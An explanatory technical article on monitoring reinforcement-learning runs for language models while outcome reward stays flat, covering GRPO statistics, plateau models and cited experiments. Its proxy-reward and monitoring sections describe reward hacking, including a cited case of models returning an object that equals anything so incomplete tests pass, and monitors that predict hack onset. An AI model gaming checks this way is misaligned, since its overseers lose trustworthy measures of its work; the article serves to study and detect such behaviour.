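# Monitoring outcome-reward reinforcement learning while the reward curve is flat

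## How outcome-reward training works and what the reward curve shows

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score for each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models use it to make reasoning models, which write out their working at length, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the simplest version, the score depends only on the final answer. A program called the verifier checks the answer and returns an outcome reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the correctness of its answers, with no constraint on its reasoning. The model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose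 from 15.6% to 77.9%.

That model could already solve some problems when training began, so there were correct answers to reinforce. On harder problems there may be almost none. The people running the job watch a plot of average reward at each training step, which can stay near zero for hundreds of steps. Some of these plateaus end in a jump and others never end. The run occupies expensive hardware during a plateau, so someone has to decide whether to let it continue. How much they can learn from the plot depends on what happens inside a single step.

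### One training step

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is one complete response sampled from that distribution.

Suppose the prompts are mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, converted their training problems to this form because a program can check integers reliably. A step begins with 48 problems. The policy produces a group of 16 rollouts for each problem, and the verifier scores all 768 rollouts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used this batch size in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, but some batches are much larger, such as the one in *DAPO*, which has 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each.

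Next comes a comparison within each group, from which Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm for this kind of training, takes its name. Every rollout receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards in its group. *OR Else* (2026) explains that the tiny constant ε prevents division by a standard deviation of zero or nearly zero. A positive advantage means the rollout did better than its group's average. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate how well the policy should do on a prompt. GRPO uses the group mean instead of that network, which is why it often needs far more samples per prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

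One success among sixteen rollouts gives a mean reward of 0.0625 and a sample standard deviation of 0.25. Ignoring ε, the successful rollout gets an advantage of +3.75 and each failure gets −0.25. With eight successes, the advantages are about +0.97 and −0.97. Training therefore reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one.

The update raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the others. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Evolution Reasoner*), so correct steps in a failed attempt also become less probable. GRPO also limits each round of updates by clipping the ratio of new to old probabilities. Yu and colleagues calculate that, under the common setting of 0.2, a token that starts with probability 0.01 gives the update no incentive to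 raise it further once it reaches 0.012.

### Groups that give no update

If all sixteen rollouts fail, the mean is 0, so every r_i − mean is 0 and so is every advantage. The failures therefore do not make those wrong answers less likely. The advantages are also all 0 if all sixteen rollouts succeed. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, call a prompt with either result a zero-variance prompt and its rollouts a zero-variance group. The zeros come from subtracting the mean, so changing the division does not remove them. Khatri and colleagues also tried dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and not dividing at all, and under either variant a group with identical rewards still has advantages of 0.

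Standard GRPO includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which can change the parameters even when the reward does not. Extra terms in the reward matter more for reading the curve. Guo and colleagues scored the format of a response as well as its accuracy, and Yu and colleagues subtracted points for excessive length. Sixteen wrong answers can then receive different rewards, and both the parameters and the logged average reward can change for reasons unrelated to solving the problem.

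How often does a group come out blank? If the policy solves a prompt with probability p on each independent attempt, all G rollouts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1−p)^G. The chance of a zero-variance group, in the form that Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, states it, is

p^G + (1−p)^G

With p = 0.01 and G = 16, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.99^16, or about 0.85. About 85% of groups therefore give no update, and only about seven of the 48 prompts in a step contribute. At p = 0.001, more than 98% of groups give no update, which leaves less than one useful prompt per step on average. Real training sets mix easy and hard prompts, and Koyluoglu found that about half of the rollouts on standard mathematics data were in groups that give no update. Training libraries can log the share of these groups; Swift logs it as frac_reward_zero_std.

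The DAPO recipe, a popular remedy, changes the meaning of the curve because it discards zero-variance groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. For a single prompt, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts needed to see at least one success and one failure as 1/(p(1−p)) − 1. That is 3 attempts at p = 0.5, 100 at p = 0.01 and 1,000 at p = 0.001. The "steps" reported for such runs normally count updates, and the number of sampling rounds behind them can be several times larger. Filtering also raises the average reward. A mixed group of sixteen has at least one success, so the average over the surviving groups cannot fall below 1/16, or 6.25%, however bad the policy is. A plateau near zero is therefore visible only in the rewards from before the filter.

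### The resolution of the curve

With 768 rollouts per step, the smallest reading above zero is 1/768, or 0.13%. If a step shows no successes, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/768, or 0.4%, so a reading of zero is compatible with a policy that succeeds once in every 256 attempts. This limit comes from setting the chance of 768 failures in a row, (1−p)^768, to 5% and solving for the success rate p. It is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/N after N failures and no successes.

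| True success rate p | Chance that a group of 16 gives no update | Chance that a step of 768 shows no success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | 0.04% |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 46% |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 93% |

A policy's success rate could rise tenfold, from one in ten thousand attempts to one in a thousand, and both rates would look like zero on an axis that runs from 0 to 1. Pooling the attempts from ten steps helps, since 7,680 failures with no successes lower the upper limit on the success rate to about 0.04%, but those attempts come from ten slightly different policies.

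These sums assume that attempts are independent and that every prompt is equally hard. The second assumption is plainly false for most training sets, and it makes the curve look more informative than it is. If one prompt in fifty is solvable, with a 5% chance per attempt, and the rest are hopeless, the average success rate is still 0.001. But with prompts drawn at random from a large pool, the chance of a blank step rises from 46% to 58%. If the policy instead always solves one prompt in a thousand and never solves any other, the average is again 0.001, but 95% of steps are blank, and the successes produce no update because every attempt in the group gets the same reward. In that extreme case, the step amounts to 48 observations, and the upper limit on the success rate after a blank step is about 6%, compared with the optimistic 0.4% obtained by assuming equal difficulty.

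Yu and colleagues found that the final reward on training prompts often had little correlation with accuracy on a validation set, which they attribute to overfitting. Khatri and colleagues held 1,000 prompts out of training and ran 16 attempts on each every 100 steps. If all 16,000 attempts in one round failed, the upper limit on the success rate would be near 0.02%, on the same generous assumptions.

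A related measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, it equals 1 − (1−p)^k. A policy with p = 0.001 has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@128 of about 12%, so a larger k makes a faint ability much easier to detect. Even a pass@128 of 0% doesn't prove that the ability is absent. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that score on a family of programming puzzles that the same model later learned to solve, after a warm-up stage with partial credit.

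### Proxy reward and gold reward

Even a perfectly precise average reward includes the verifier's errors. The flawed score used in training is called the proxy reward. The gold reward is a more faithful score of the intended task, which researchers use only for measurement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied both rewards using learned scoring models instead of verifiers. A large scoring model supplied the gold reward, and proxy models were trained on its judgements. As training pushed the proxy reward up, the gold reward first rose and then fell.

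Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the intended task. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it for the whole policy, as a regime in which increasing proxy reward strictly decreases true reward. Counting hacks requires a definition that applies to a single rollout. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs against an incomplete set of tests, and counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on those tests and below 0.1 on the complete set. In one such hack, instead of sorting a list, the program returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected output succeeds.

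A 0-or-1 verifier gives a successful hack the same reward of 1 as an honest solution. A reward curve at zero therefore limits the combined rate of hacks and honest solutions, which is probably below 0.4% of rollouts, or below whatever the upper limit becomes after accounting for unequal difficulty. When the curve jumps, someone must check a gold reward or read the rollouts to tell whether the policy has found a solution or a loophole.

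### What a monitor predicts, and how to score it

During a plateau, a monitor may be used to predict whether learning will start, training will collapse, or reward hacking will appear. A signal that predicts one of these may be useless for another. Learning should eventually raise the gold reward. In a collapse, the policy itself breaks down. Yu and colleagues saw early runs in which policy entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token, fell quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. They also associate very high entropy with gibberish and repetition. If the reward is already zero, a collapse doesn't show on the reward curve because the reward can't fall further.

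Most of the early-warning evidence for reward hacking comes from runs whose reward was rising. In the experiments of Beigi and colleagues, for example, the reward was the fraction of tests passed, so partial successes counted, and the proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86. Their signals may not behave the same way under a flat outcome reward.

Onset is the first training step at which a behaviour passes a stated frequency and stays there. Beigi and colleagues require a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, which their run reached around step 164. Lead time is the number of steps between a signal's alarm and the event it predicts. Their main signal, which comes from questioning the model about fixed solutions, crossed 0.35 near step 124, a lead of about 40 steps. They call that threshold descriptive. Nearby thresholds give the same order of events, but someone monitoring a live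 run would have to set the alarm threshold beforehand. Their score for reasoning about exploits crossed its threshold of 0.25 near step 103, about 60 steps before onset. A lead time therefore means little unless the alarm and onset thresholds are both stated. It also depends on what counts as a step, since Guo and colleagues count each policy update as one, while Yu and colleagues make 16 updates for every round of sampling.

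Some monitors are probes, small classifiers that predict a property from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Beigi and colleagues use activation probes too, but what they call "direct probes" are questions put to the model. The usual score for a probe or any other detector is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

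AUROC does not reflect how rare hacked rollouts are, and early in a run they are very rare. If one rollout in a hundred is a hack, a detector that catches 90% of hacked rollouts and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones raises about eleven false alarms for every hack it catches.

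## Why reward stays flat and then jumps

A GRPO run that never samples a correct answer has nothing to reinforce, and running it for longer does not help. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning on language models, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps on a task far beyond the model. A run by Sun and colleagues stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then climbed to nearly 100%. The first 156 steps of the two runs would be hard to tell apart on an ordinary plot, because the second run's correct answers were too rare to see.

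### The DELTA puzzles

The second run comes from DELTA, a benchmark of synthetic programming problems. Part of it adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Factories are made of pullers, which remove the colour at the front of the tape and route the robot based on that colour, and painters, which add a colour at the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text syntax for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so that no model could have seen the solutions during pretraining. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept a tape if it contains a given run of colours, such as red, yellow, yellow. A program earns the outcome reward only if it passes every test case.

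Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters, solved none of the HAS test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. In one failed program, the factory rejects a robot as soon as a colour breaks the pattern, even though the pattern might still appear later on the tape. Training with plain GRPO on 742 puzzles stalled.

Test cases can help with this problem, because the verifier can reward a program for the share of them it passes. This partial reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. It had not taught the model to solve the tasks, but it was enough of a warm-up. Sun and colleagues then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 more steps before rising sharply, and the finished model solved the whole test set. In one of its programs, the factory goes back to looking for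 the start of the pattern whenever a match breaks, the step the failed program lacked.

At a success rate just under 1%, a step of 768 rollouts yields about seven successes, while a rate of one in 10,000 yields one about every 13 steps. The model therefore had something to learn from throughout the run. The 450 steps took roughly 500 GPU-hours, at three days per 1,000 steps on 16 high-end GPUs. Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, a term from supervised learning for networks that fit their training data long before they generalise, though here the training score itself jumps.

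They saw the same pattern with a larger model, Nemotron-14B, on HAS, and with the original model on REGEX, a family about matching repeated patterns. The REGEX run later collapsed when training continued after convergence, so monitoring is still useful after a successful jump. Success also jumped on ball simulations, where the model must write a program that predicts the position of a ball bouncing inside a moving or rotating container. The model could already solve a few of these, so the researchers skipped the warm-up and used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. Success stayed near zero until about step 200 and then rose to about 70%. Apparently, a jump doesn't require partial credit if the policy already has some successes. However, the published settings use a single random seed, so these runs don't show how much the length of a plateau varies by chance.

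Two changes to training shortened the HAS plateau, but each had a drawback. Adding up to three earlier successful attempts to a puzzle's new rollouts made the jump come earlier but slowed the climb that followed. Showing the model its failed test cases and letting it continue also made the jump come earlier, but it made training less stable.

Partial credit must be available before the first full success, and some reward schemes that look dense do not provide it. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a path-finding task on a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never solved it. They tried two methods that reward individual reasoning steps, scoring each step by completing the solution from that point many times and counting the successes. No completion succeeded, so every step scored zero.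 When a stronger model wrote the completions, about half of the steps received a non-zero score, but the trained model degenerated into repeating characters.

Even when a model earns partial credit, it may never learn to pass every test. In PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, the factory must put colours at the front of the tape, although painters write only at the end. The share of tests passed rose modestly and levelled off, much as it had on HAS, but full passes stayed at zero. The partial-credit curves alone gave little reason to expect different outcomes. Unlike PREPEND, HAS had occasional full passes, at a rate below one in 10,000.

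Training on an easier family of puzzles first can take the place of partial credit. Sun and colleagues trained a model on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate ones, and finally on HAS. The intermediate families, REGEX and COMPR, were about equally hard for a panel of four language models. The model mastered HAS almost completely after training on REGEX, but stayed at a low success rate after COMPR. REGEX and HAS puzzles both involve checking the tape for a pattern, whereas COMPR puzzles involve treating the tape as a binary number and checking whether it exceeds a threshold. Similarity to the target family seems to have mattered more than difficulty, though the evidence is thin because each branch had only one run.

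### A toy model of the plateau

Much of this can be reproduced with one prompt and one parameter. The following calculation is a toy model, not a published result. Let the policy solve the prompt with probability

p = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ)

where θ is the only thing that training can change. The expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1−p), so gradient ascent with learning rate η moves θ at speed ηp(1−p). To turn this into the speed of p itself, multiply by the slope again:

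dp/dt = ηp²(1−p)²

A small p slows learning twice. The policy rarely succeeds, so it rarely receives a push, and when p is small each push on θ changes p only slightly. While p is small the solution is close to p(t) = p₀/(1 − ηp₀t), where p₀ is the starting value, and this expression shoots up at

t ≈ 1/(ηp₀)

Suppose the success probability p starts at p₀ = 0.001, with time measured in units of 1/η, where η is the learning rate. After 500 units, p has only doubled to 0.002. It reaches 1% after about 900 units and 10% after about 1,000, then takes only 27 more to reach 90%. The same equation governs the plateau and the rise, so no sudden event causes the jump.

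*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives the same p²(1−p)² law for small problems with several tasks, plus a term for interference between the tasks. It also explains that supervised learning avoids this kind of plateau because the learner is given the right answer instead of having to wait for a success, which removes one of the two factors of p. In the toy model, the time to reach 50% from p₀ = 0.001 would then fall from 1,013 units to about 8.

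GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the reward, which for a 0-or-1 reward is √(p(1−p)). If it used the exact value, the speed would become η[p(1−p)]^(3/2) and the plateau would shrink to about 2/(η√p₀), or 63 units in the example. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that this idealised version is equivalent to maximising 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p.

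Real groups are too small to match the idealised version, in which the division would multiply the gradient by 1/√p, or about 32 at p = 0.001. When p is far below 1/G, almost every group that gives any update contains exactly one success. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups implies that the division then multiplies the gradient by about √(G−1), which is just under 4 for a group of 16. The table gives the time to reach 50% success, in units of 1/η.

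| Starting success rate p₀ | No division | Exact standard deviation | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 108 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 | about 270 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 200 | about 2,600 |

So for rare successes the division helps by a roughly constant factor, and a tenfold lower starting rate still means a plateau about ten times as long. A policy that starts with a success rate of one in 10,000 spends about 99% of the wait with a rate below 1%. That fits the shape of the HAS run, but so would many other growth laws. If p₀ is exactly zero, the plateau never ends, but we can't conclude that p₀ is zero from 156 steps without reward.

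In the toy model, 1/p falls linearly while p is small and the division adds only a constant factor. Extending that line to zero gives approximately the time of the jump, so a monitor could predict the jump from two precise measurements of p. Such precision is hard to get during the plateau. With p₀ = 0.001, ten steps of 768 rollouts yield about 8 successes at the start and 15 halfway through the plateau, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

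The toy model uses the expected gradient, whereas a real run has to wait for actual successes. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of this in a model trained on a single hard problem. The reward was often zero until one attempt happened to succeed, and the model then learned the problem quickly. The toy model also leaves out clipping, and it cannot describe prompts that earn rewards but still fail to improve.

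The toy model's most serious omission is the effect that prompts have on each other. A real policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so success on one can raise or lower the success rate on another. The toy model also describes the policy only by p, its success rate on a single prompt. If a network can get better at parts of a problem before it solves any whole one, it may make progress that even a perfect measurement of p would miss.

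### How progress on short problems reaches long ones

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which reward stays flat and then jumps. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is another name for outcome-reward training. The task is to start from a given state and apply L operations in the right order. Each prompt lists the operations, and the policy earns a reward of 1 if its final state is correct. The model is a single-layer transformer, the standard design for language models. It already knows how to carry out any one operation, but it has to learn to direct its attention at each step to the operation that comes next.

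Let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated wrong one, and let d be the number of possible states. Once attention has begun to favour the right operation, success on a problem of length L is approximately

1/d + (1 − 1/d)·Δ^L

and the gradient is proportional to Δ^L(1−Δ). The first term of the success rate is luck. The power of L in the second produces the plateau. Suppose for simplicity that Δ is the same at every length. As it rises from 0.5 to 0.9, success on 5-step problems goes from 3% to 59%, leaving luck aside, while success on 45-step problems stays below 1%. A further rise to 0.99 takes the long problems to 64%. The skill improved all along, but the reward on long problems showed only the last part of the improvement.

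A model trained only on the long problems would not get that far. Huang and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training learns problems up to a certain length, C_B, which depends on how firmly the model has learned the single operations. On problems more than twice that long, success is at chance and the gradient is at most of order d^−Ω(L) while attention is still spread almost evenly, so the gradient shrinks exponentially with problem length. Supervised training on the intermediate states does not have this barrier.

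Training on a mix of problem lengths helps the model learn long problems because all lengths use the same attention weights. Short problems give a usable gradient first, which sharpens the attention that long problems need. The paper calls this an implicit curriculum because easy problems prepare the model for hard ones without a planned schedule. How smoothly the curriculum runs depends on R, the ratio between each length and the next.

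If R is moderate, the next length begins to produce a gradient while the current one is still improving, so progress continues with only short delays. If R is large, the current length is almost solved before the next one produces a useful gradient. By then, the factor 1−Δ has made the gradient from the solved problems very small, and only that gradient is still sharpening attention. The resulting plateau lasts on the order of (L_max/η)·d^(C_B−1) updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, where L_max is the longest length. With a moderate R, the upper bound is smaller by a factor of d^(C_B²/(C_B+R)). In both cases, once success on a length reaches 1%, it rises to 99% comparatively fast.

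In small-scale runs close to the theory, with 96 states, training on a mixture of problems of lengths 5, 15 and 45 progressed from each length to the next. With lengths 5 and 35, success on the longer problems stayed near zero to the end of training. The second run confirms the predicted plateau but does not test whether the predicted jump follows.

Huang and colleagues then trained real language models to multiply two N-digit numbers, with 1,000 GRPO updates per run and a reward for the exact product. When trained on one length at a time, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps on 3-digit and 4-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for the whole run on 5-digit numbers. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned 4, 5 and 6 digits in separate runs and generalized to some lengths it had not trained on, up to 9 digits.

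For mixed training, the smaller model received either every length from 3 to 9 or only 3, 6 and 9. The larger model received either 4, 6 and 10 or 4, 10 and 18. When the lengths were closely spaced, accuracy rose sharply on one length after another, and the hardest reached a non-trivial accuracy. When the gaps were wide, accuracy on the next length had a long plateau, and accuracy on the hardest stayed at zero throughout. Zero means no correct answers on 200 test problems, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5%.

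These results agree with the theory in direction, but the theorems do not give the gap size at which a plateau appears. In them, any fixed ratio counts as moderate, and a ratio is large only if it grows with the number of states. As a rough measure of the gaps, long multiplication of two N-digit numbers takes about N² single-digit products, so going from 4 to 10 digits multiplies the work by about six. By this count, every gap in the closely spaced mixtures is below a factor of three, and the first gap in each of the others is at least four. The small-scale runs are consistent with this, with smooth progress at a ratio of three and a plateau at seven. Four mixtures and two small-scale runs are not enough to establish a threshold, and a language model may not use long multiplication.

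### Training with no easy problems

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where a training set has no easy problems, using another one-layer transformer. Each prompt lists the links of two separate chains of n points and names a starting point, and the policy must find the end of that point's chain. It can do this by moving forward one link at a time. At first, it is only slightly more likely to move forward than backward, and it sometimes jumps to the other chain.

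A problem is simple if its starting point is close to the end of the chain. If a fraction c of the training problems is simple and the rest start far from the end, the policy learns to make each move forward with probability at least 1−ε in time of order n²/(cε²). Halving the share of simple problems doubles this bound. If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the policy barely changes for a time exponential in n. A policy that wanders over a long distance will almost certainly lose track of its chain before it reaches an end, so the final answer carries almost no information about whether the early moves were right.

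A wandering policy in this task ends on the correct chain about half the time, so the plateau is near 50%. A reward well above zero therefore doesn't prove that the policy has begun to learn.

The two theories seem to disagree about gaps between simple and hard problems, probably because their prompts differ. Ran-Milo and colleagues allow a wide gap, and their proof even requires one, though they think this requirement is an artefact of the method. Their prompts list the same number of links wherever the starting point is, so a policy that has learned to move forward can do so at any distance. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, longer problems have longer prompts, so attention can go wrong in more places. A gap is also less harmful than a complete lack of simple problems, because the wait, though long, grows only as a power of the problem's size rather than exponentially.

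Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using systems of arithmetic equations in which one variable depends on others. A copy trained only on problems of the highest complexity, 15, scored 52.9% on test problems of that complexity. A copy trained on an even mixture of complexities from 1 to 15 scored 96.2%, and one trained on nothing harder than complexity 10 still scored 91.6%. Simple problems also helped in a control experiment that kept the number of complexity levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget the same, so variety alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Training only on very simple problems did not work.

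The paper describes training on hard problems alone as a complete failure to generalise. That seems too strong for a model that gets more than half of the hardest problems right. The experiment is good evidence that easy problems help, but it does not reproduce the theorem's exponential wait, and its reward was well above zero.

### How far the theories carry to large models

In both theories, problems differ mainly in length and all require the same skill, so progress on an easy problem can hardly harm a hard one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real problems differ in other ways, and that a hard one may need rare skills that no easy one teaches. The HAS plateau fits their account poorly, because that run trained on a single family, with no easier family in the mixture. The toy model, in which the success rate grows slowly from a tiny value, describes the plateau better.

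The most direct counter-evidence comes from Qu and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 mathematics problems that it had failed in all of 128 long attempts, either alone or together with 256 easier problems that it solved about 30% of the time. The mixture sped up early progress on the hard problems, but progress then levelled off, and the model solved fewer of them than when it trained on hard problems alone. Mixing in still easier problems, with a success rate of about 60%, led it to solve even fewer of the hard ones.

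The implicit curriculum can explain a temporary plateau, because a step from 30% to almost zero is a wide gap. It does not explain why the model did better with no easy problems at all, since under that theory long problems on their own should give almost no gradient.

Interference explains it more naturally. In the two-task version of the model by Schaul and colleagues, with success rates p₁ and p₂, the first task improves at a speed proportional to

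2p₁²(1−p₁)² − p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)

With p₁ at 1% and p₂ at 50%, the second term is more than ten times the first, so the hard task gets worse while the easy one improves. The interference fades once the model has learned the easy task, but by then p₁ is below its starting value, so the hard task's plateau is longer.

Qu and colleagues checked this by training on two problems at a time, one hard and one easy. They compared two easy problems that the model solved about equally often, one worded similarly to the hard problem and one not. The dissimilar problem slowed learning of the hard one considerably. They report in the text that the similar problem sped up learning slightly, but in a figure caption that it slowed learning, so the size of any benefit is doubtful. The difference between the two easy problems is consistent with the results for REGEX and COMPR in DELTA, which were also about equally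 difficult.

Prakash and Buvanesh found both outcomes in their path-finding task. When they trained the model on an equal mix of the previously unsolvable ten-by-ten graphs and graphs with five branches of five nodes, it learned to solve the ten-by-ten graphs. It did not learn to solve them when the easier graphs had only two branches, or branches of only two nodes. With two-branch graphs in the mixture, the model often explored just two branches before answering, which is not enough on a graph with ten. The average reward settled near 0.5 because the model had learned to solve only the easy half of the data. A mixture of all four kinds of graph also worked, and they recommend including every available difficulty when nobody knows which one will help. The results of Qu and colleagues suggest that this advice is safer for variants of one task than for a broad collection of mathematics problems.

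## Finer measurements of success

In Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding runs, a model that had learned only the easy half of its problems earned an average reward near 0.5. Counting successes separately for each group reveals such a split. Other measurements can detect change when the average is zero, but they require extra attempts, reference solutions or known correct answers.

### Groups with no success

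Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, track the zero-accuracy ratio, the share of prompts in a batch whose rollouts all fail. Measuring it needs no extra rollouts, because it uses the ones training has already produced and scored. It equals one minus pass@k, where k is the group size.

Suppose that 16 of the 768 rollouts in a step succeed, for an average reward of 2.1%. If all 16 come from one prompt, the ratio is 47/48, or 98%, and the step gives no reward-driven update. If they come from 16 different prompts, the ratio is 67% and 16 groups give an update. The ratio therefore shows how widely successes are spread. It is no better than the average reward at detecting very rare successes, because almost every one is alone in its group. At a success rate of 0.001 on every prompt, a step has on average 0.77 successes and 0.76 groups with a success.

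Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.86 between this ratio and relative performance. They compared two variants of GRPO at a series of checkpoints, dividing each variant's test score by the higher of the two scores at that checkpoint. The variant with more unsolved prompts tended to be behind. But they compared the two runs at the same moment, while reward was rising, so the result doesn't show that a falling ratio comes before a jump. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run also resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p < 0.001 suggests.

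Their training method, AERO, is a better test because it lowers the ratio directly. It makes eight attempts at every prompt, then two more at a time on prompts with no success, until one attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 0.261 with AERO and 0.336 with GRPO, but test accuracy was only 34.5% against 34.0%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.28). On a 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 0.178 against 0.244, and accuracy was 48.0% against 46.9% (p = 0.05). AERO's main advantage was that it used about half the compute.

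Extra attempts per prompt lower the ratio even if the policy has not improved. A prompt with a 5% success rate produces an all-failed group 66% of the time with 8 attempts and 44% of the time with 16. Ratios are therefore comparable only at the same group size.

The share of zero-variance groups, which training libraries can log, counts all-failed and all-correct groups together. It can stay constant while a policy improves, because all-correct groups replace all-failed ones. The share is still useful when read alongside accuracy. For example, *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that trained the model Qwen3-8B to predict which position a user of the forum Hacker News would take in a discussion. Validation accuracy rose from 21.4% to 25.0% in 150 steps, then plateaued, reaching only 25.4% by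 step 300. Over the same run, the share of groups with differing rewards fell from 44.0% in the first 50 steps to 40.3% in the last 50.

If the model had had a 25% chance of success on every prompt, about 90% of its groups of eight answers would have contained both right and wrong ones. It apparently gave much the same answer every time on many prompts, whether right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues say only that sparse contrast and the plateau occurred together, since three runs of one recipe can't support a stronger claim.

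*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect of the penalty for drifting from the reference model by training on 190 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had answered either always correctly or always incorrectly in 512 attempts. The penalty dominated the updates during this training.

The penalty for diverging from the reference model has no gradient while the policy still equals that model, so a policy with no successes from the start does not change. If easier prompts have already moved the policy, the penalty pulls it back towards the reference model. Parameter changes during a stretch without successes are therefore not evidence of learning. All-failed groups normally give no reward-driven update, but AERO replaces the group mean with (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), so wrong answers in these groups still receive a small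 negative advantage.

### How many groups must succeed

The zero-accuracy ratio describes one batch. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) adds up the chances of success over a whole run and uses the total to predict whether the run will discover a rare behaviour.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit and the player has a key and a hammer. In most games the key works four times in five, but in a few it never works and only the hammer does. A failed attempt looks the same in either case. With a reliable kind of lock, the hammer is the better choice after two failures, but the researchers made that switch rare in the training games. They then ran GRPO for 200 steps of 512 playthroughs each, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time.

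The results were nearly all or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle tested, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some of them. The paper defines a run as taking off if it learns to switch for more than half of the nine kinds.

Let q_i be the probability, before reinforcement learning, that one attempt at problem i switches at the right time and wins. With groups of N attempts, and each problem presented r times, the expected number of successful groups is

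D = Σ r·[1 − (1 − q_i)^N]

where the sum runs over the distinct problems. Across 400 runs, the chance of taking off followed

P = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47·log₁₀ D))

This gives about a 10% chance at D = 10, even odds at 35 and 90% at 80.

The number of successful attempts predicts takeoff less well than the number of groups with at least one success. With the same 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256, although the hammer won about as often. A second winner in a group adds little, because the first already pushes the policy towards the hammer. When the researchers showed the 400 problems from the large-group runs eight times each, all 10 runs took off. The group count also predicted the effect of a larger budget. At one level of rarity where no run had taken off, it predicted that 15.1 of 20 runs would take off with four or eight times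 the budget, and 15 did.

If the threshold is fixed, the wait is inversely proportional to the starting success rate, as in the toy model of the previous section. With 48 groups of 16 per step, a policy with a success rate of 0.001 would reach 35 expected successful groups in about 46 steps, and one with a rate of 0.0001 in about 460. The second figure's closeness to the 450-step plateau on the HAS puzzles is probably a coincidence, because the threshold of 35 comes from one synthetic game and one recipe. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer raised the threshold by a factor of two to three, and dividing advantages by the standard deviation raised it by a factor of about 1.5. Model size made no detectable difference, but the largest model had only 85 million parameters.

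The key usually worked in these games, so average reward was not near zero, which may make discovery harder than on a true zero-reward plateau. When the switch was too rare for any run to learn it, training on the key's successes reduced the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half. Without a rewarded alternative, the rare behaviour would not become rarer in this way, so fewer successful groups might be enough.

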